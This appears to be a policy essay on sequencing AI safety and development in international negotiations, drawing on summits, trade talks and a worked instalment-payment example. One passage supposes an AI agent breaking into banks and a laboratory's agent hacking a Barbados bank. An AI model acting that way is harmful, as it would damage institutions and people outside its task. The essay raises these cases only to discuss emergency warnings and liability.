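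But not every skill carries over to frontier risk. An investigator who is good at tracing mobile money fraud can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The New Delhi speakers also thought governments had only 12 to 24 months to establish effective oversight of frontier AI. If they were right, a government that first spent three years fighting scams would turn to frontier AI at least a year too late. Politicians might also stop after dealing with present harms, because that work is more popular. A government that begins with present harms should set a date for taking up frontier risk, or assign the two jobs to different people from the start.

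### Negotiating both as one package

Mottley told the Bridgetown summit that safety and inclusion could not be separated, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people (谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Barbados is a high-income country, but it negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN and shares many of their worries about being small and dependent on foreign suppliers.

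Stauffacher would also join safety and development in one bargain, and wants the access to be "real, funded, and early". Early delivery matters because a country could accept both parts of the bargain in the same document and still be right to object if its duties started in January and its computing time arrived five years later.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, seems to hold a similar view. He told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This is compatible with accepting a slowdown in return for guaranteed access, though he did not propose one.

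Countries can discuss safety and development at the same meeting without making a deal that links them. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants in Bridgetown supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. But the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, and neither proposal depended on the other, so a rich state could welcome the safety initiative and ignore the proposal to share chips.

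When safety and development are negotiated as a real package, a dispute over one part can hold up the rest. Governments might agree in a month on how to warn one another about a dangerous model, then spend three years arguing over who pays for data centres. They should be able to start sharing warnings before they settle the funding.

Some governments may also offer critical minerals, rather than safety commitments, in exchange for access to AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including her country's cobalt, and that South Africa did something similar. Minerals could give poorer countries more bargaining power than a promise not to build frontier models they couldn't afford anyway, but the result might be a trade of minerals for chips that does nothing for safety.

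### Letting frontier states go first

Only a few countries can build the most dangerous systems, so they could agree on limits among themselves and bring in others later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes doing this in stages. The United States and China, possibly with like-minded countries, would start by monitoring AI developments, sharing information and setting up secure channels between senior officials. They would then move from voluntary commitments to negotiated limits, including a ban on training above a strict threshold and checks on chip production and use. At that stage more countries would make commitments and invest in shared research.

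Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the 2023 Bletchley summit, gives three reasons why rich states prefer small groups. Small groups can agree faster, they include the countries that create most of the risk, and their rules may spread. The global minimum tax on large companies, for example, began in talks among the OECD and the G20 and eventually involved more than 130 countries.

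Adan nevertheless favours early inclusion. AI capabilities spread as costs fall, so safety will eventually depend on many more governments. If one country allowed the publication of a biological design tool useful for making weapons, it could endanger all the others. Countries that help write an agreement are more likely to stay committed to it, while those left out might join a rival group. The talks would also lose the expertise of people who label AI's training data or deal with problems that richer countries seldom see. Adan adds that it is unfair to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

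The first of these arguments has become stronger since 2023. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, rich states have little time to agree among themselves before the same capabilities are available almost everywhere. Adan's warning about rival groups also looks reasonable now that most founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization are in the Global South. But exclusion was not the only reason to join, since one founder, Kazakhstan, also belongs to Pax Silica.

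Adan's examples of agreements failing because they excluded countries are less convincing. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment collapsed in 1998, and she suggests that leaving countries out created mistrust. But the OECD members negotiating it also disagreed with one another, and France withdrew from the talks. The European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012 after protests about internet freedom. Developing countries had good reasons to dislike both agreements, but rich countries' own politics were a large part of why they failed.

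The minimum tax is also a mixed precedent for starting with a small group. The group's rules spread widely, but Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join the deal in October 2021. Two years later, African countries won a UN vote to begin work on a separate tax convention, over the opposition of most rich states. Many of the countries that had joined the deal late still wanted a different forum.

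*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, uses the toxic waste trade to show what can happen when countries' rules differ. In the 1980s companies shipped waste from rich countries to poorer ones with weaker laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. AI companies could similarly test risky products wherever the rules were weakest. The paper suggests three possible reasons why developing countries missed the early safety summits: they were not invited, they lacked the staff, or the programme did not cover their concerns. Inviting them would solve only the first problem. As a partial remedy, the paper recommends consulting absent governments after each summit and letting them propose subjects for the next.

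Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, since the General Assembly had already adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, but most of them had probably missed the smaller meetings. A short agreement between the United States and China on emergency contacts would do those countries little harm, but a treaty that limited which chips they could buy would be much harder to defend if they had no part in writing it.

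### Who should deliver first?

Even a fair package can fail if one side delivers and the other does not. Suppose a richer state offers a partner country access to AI in exchange for a safety commitment. In this invented example, the access leaves the partner better off by 6 and the richer state worse off by 2. The commitment leaves the richer state better off by 5 and the partner worse off by 3. If both keep their promises, the partner gains 3 overall (6 − 3) and so does the richer state (5 − 2).

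Each side would prefer the other to go first. If the provider delivers everything first, the partner can take the access and ignore its commitment, gaining 6 instead of 3 while the provider loses 2. If the partner goes first, the provider can keep its computing power, gaining 5 instead of 3 while the partner loses 3.

They can reduce the danger by dividing the exchange into six equal instalments. At each step the provider supplies access worth 1, and the partner then carries out a sixth of its commitment, at a cost of 0.5. Breaking a promise now saves the partner only 0.5, and the provider can respond by stopping later deliveries. The partner's total gain depends on when it cheats:

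| When the partner stops keeping its side | Partner's total gain |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.0 |
| Step 2 | 1.5 |
| Step 3 | 2.0 |
| Step 4 | 2.5 |
| Step 5 | 3.0 |
| Step 6 | 3.5 |
| Never | 3.0 |

The partner loses by cheating early, because it gives up most of the benefits. It breaks even if it cheats at the fifth step and gains 0.5 if it cheats at the sixth, because the provider then has nothing left to withhold. A provider that expects this may refuse to make the last delivery. The partner would then have less reason to comply at the fifth step, and cooperation could fail at each earlier step in turn.

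The last step therefore still needs reputation or enforcement, but much less. A penalty just above 0.5 would be enough, whereas a single exchange would need one above 3. The partner could leave a deposit of 0.6 with a neutral fund and get it back after the final inspection. A country that hoped for another agreement might comply without a deposit, because cheating would damage its chances.

Instalments have drawbacks. If each step needed an inspection that reduced the combined gain by 0.2, six inspections would reduce it from 6 to 4.8. A provider can supply computing time or access to a hosted model in instalments, but a partner that receives a model's complete weights has the whole model at once. With computing time and hosted models, the provider could also cut off a partner that has done nothing wrong.

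Each side must also be able to see what the other has done. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, with both sides acting in stages. Inspectors confirmed the freeze, but North Korea was also secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and construction of the reactors fell years behind. The agreement collapsed within a decade. A partner country in an AI agreement could similarly pass every inspection of its declared data centre while doing something dangerous in another.

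The invented figures give a slight reason for the partner to go first, because the provider would save only 2 by cheating and the partner would save 3. The provider's greater wealth is a stronger reason for the provider to go first. Losing some computing time would do little harm to a large economy, while a poor country that had hired inspectors with money meant for nurses could suffer badly. Going first would also help the provider persuade governments that remember earlier broken promises.

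### What other negotiations show about issue linkage

Linking issues can help governments reach a deal. The political scientist Paul Poast compared successful and failed attempts to form alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. This is encouraging for a package deal on AI, but most of those governments were negotiating over defence with only a few others. The result is weak evidence about talks among 190 countries, or about whether governments kept their promises afterwards.

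Trade talks are closer to AI because they involve many developing countries. In the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, developing countries accepted stronger protection for patents and copyright as part of a deal in which richer countries agreed to end their quotas on imported textiles and clothing. Most developing countries had to apply the stronger protections by 2000. The importing countries had until 2005 to remove the quotas, and they kept those on about half of the products, including many of the most important, until the last day.

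The importing countries did remove their clothing quotas, which shows that a long-delayed promise can be kept if it is in a binding treaty with a court-like system for disputes. But clothing exporters in Bangladesh and elsewhere waited ten years for the main benefit. Negotiators who divide AI access into instalments should check what each one contains, because a schedule can look balanced and still leave everything valuable to the end.

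The next round of trade talks showed how a package deal can stall. It began in Doha in 2001 on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and it broke down in 2008, largely over farming. In 2013 members reached a separate agreement on customs procedures, an easier subject.

An AI agreement could borrow from the customs agreement, which lets each developing country sort its duties into those it can apply at once, those that need more time, and those it will apply only after receiving help. Zambia might name a contact for serious incidents immediately, pass a reporting law within three years, and start testing health tools after donors had helped it train the testers. Governments would then argue about which tasks belonged in each group rather than about whether safety or development matters more.

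### What the summit record can and cannot show

The summits are only weak evidence for raising development first. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 that signed the Bletchley one, but the New Delhi declaration also committed them to much less. A government that endorsed it might not accept a demanding agreement.

Better evidence would be a country that refused a safety duty, joined talks about development, and later accepted the duty. None of the four summits offers a clear example. The UK moved in almost the opposite direction between Paris and New Delhi, and Nigeria signed at the two meetings that put safety first but not at the one that put development first.

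The summits also do not show that raising safety first leads developing countries to make serious commitments, because rich states carried out most of the early safety promises. Kenya, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and later joined the network of AI safety institutes, is the strongest exception, but it joined partly to protect innovation, so its case is not clear evidence for raising either safety or development first.

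A frightening AI incident may do more to win support for safety than years of careful decisions about whether to raise safety or development first. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI through testing before release, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution. It had the support of 22 leaders at first, and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The call is not binding, but it goes much further than the New Delhi declaration, and it gained signatures after a summer of serious AI incidents.

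### Which order suits which case?

In an emergency, safety should come first. If an AI agent is breaking into banks, the company responsible should warn all of them at once and share any tools or fixes that would help, whether or not their governments have signed an agreement. The tools may be as necessary as the warning, since a bank in Lusaka can't act on a warning if it lacks the software to find the weakness. Governments can discuss payment and blame after the attack has stopped, but they need to agree on emergency contacts before one starts.

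A long aid relationship can begin with development. A health ministry may care most about women dying in childbirth, and a donor that starts by discussing loss of control over superintelligence will probably lose the ministry's attention. The donor should pay for the first AI tool and include local testing, a complaints line and a trained nurse from the beginning. Problems such as fraud or faulty medical advice can then lead to wider discussions about safety. Because the two sides expect to keep working together, neither has an obvious final stage at which it could cheat without risking future cooperation.

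A government buying AI needs to raise safety first, because it has the most influence before signing the contract. Asked whether governments should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's AI in an emergency, Mottley said that this had "to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. She also thought a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A small state acting alone may be unable to get such terms from a large supplier, but several Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance.

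When a treaty restricts what developing countries may build, buy or publish, negotiators should settle safety and development together. They should specify how much help will be given and when, ask richer members to deliver first, and let poorer members start the harder duties after the help arrives. They should agree on urgent matters separately, so that a dispute over computing centres doesn't delay incident reports.

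Frontier states can start carrying out their own duties without waiting for the rest of the treaty. Other countries should still see the results of any safety tests and have a say in which risks the tests cover, particularly if their own products will later have to undergo the same tests.
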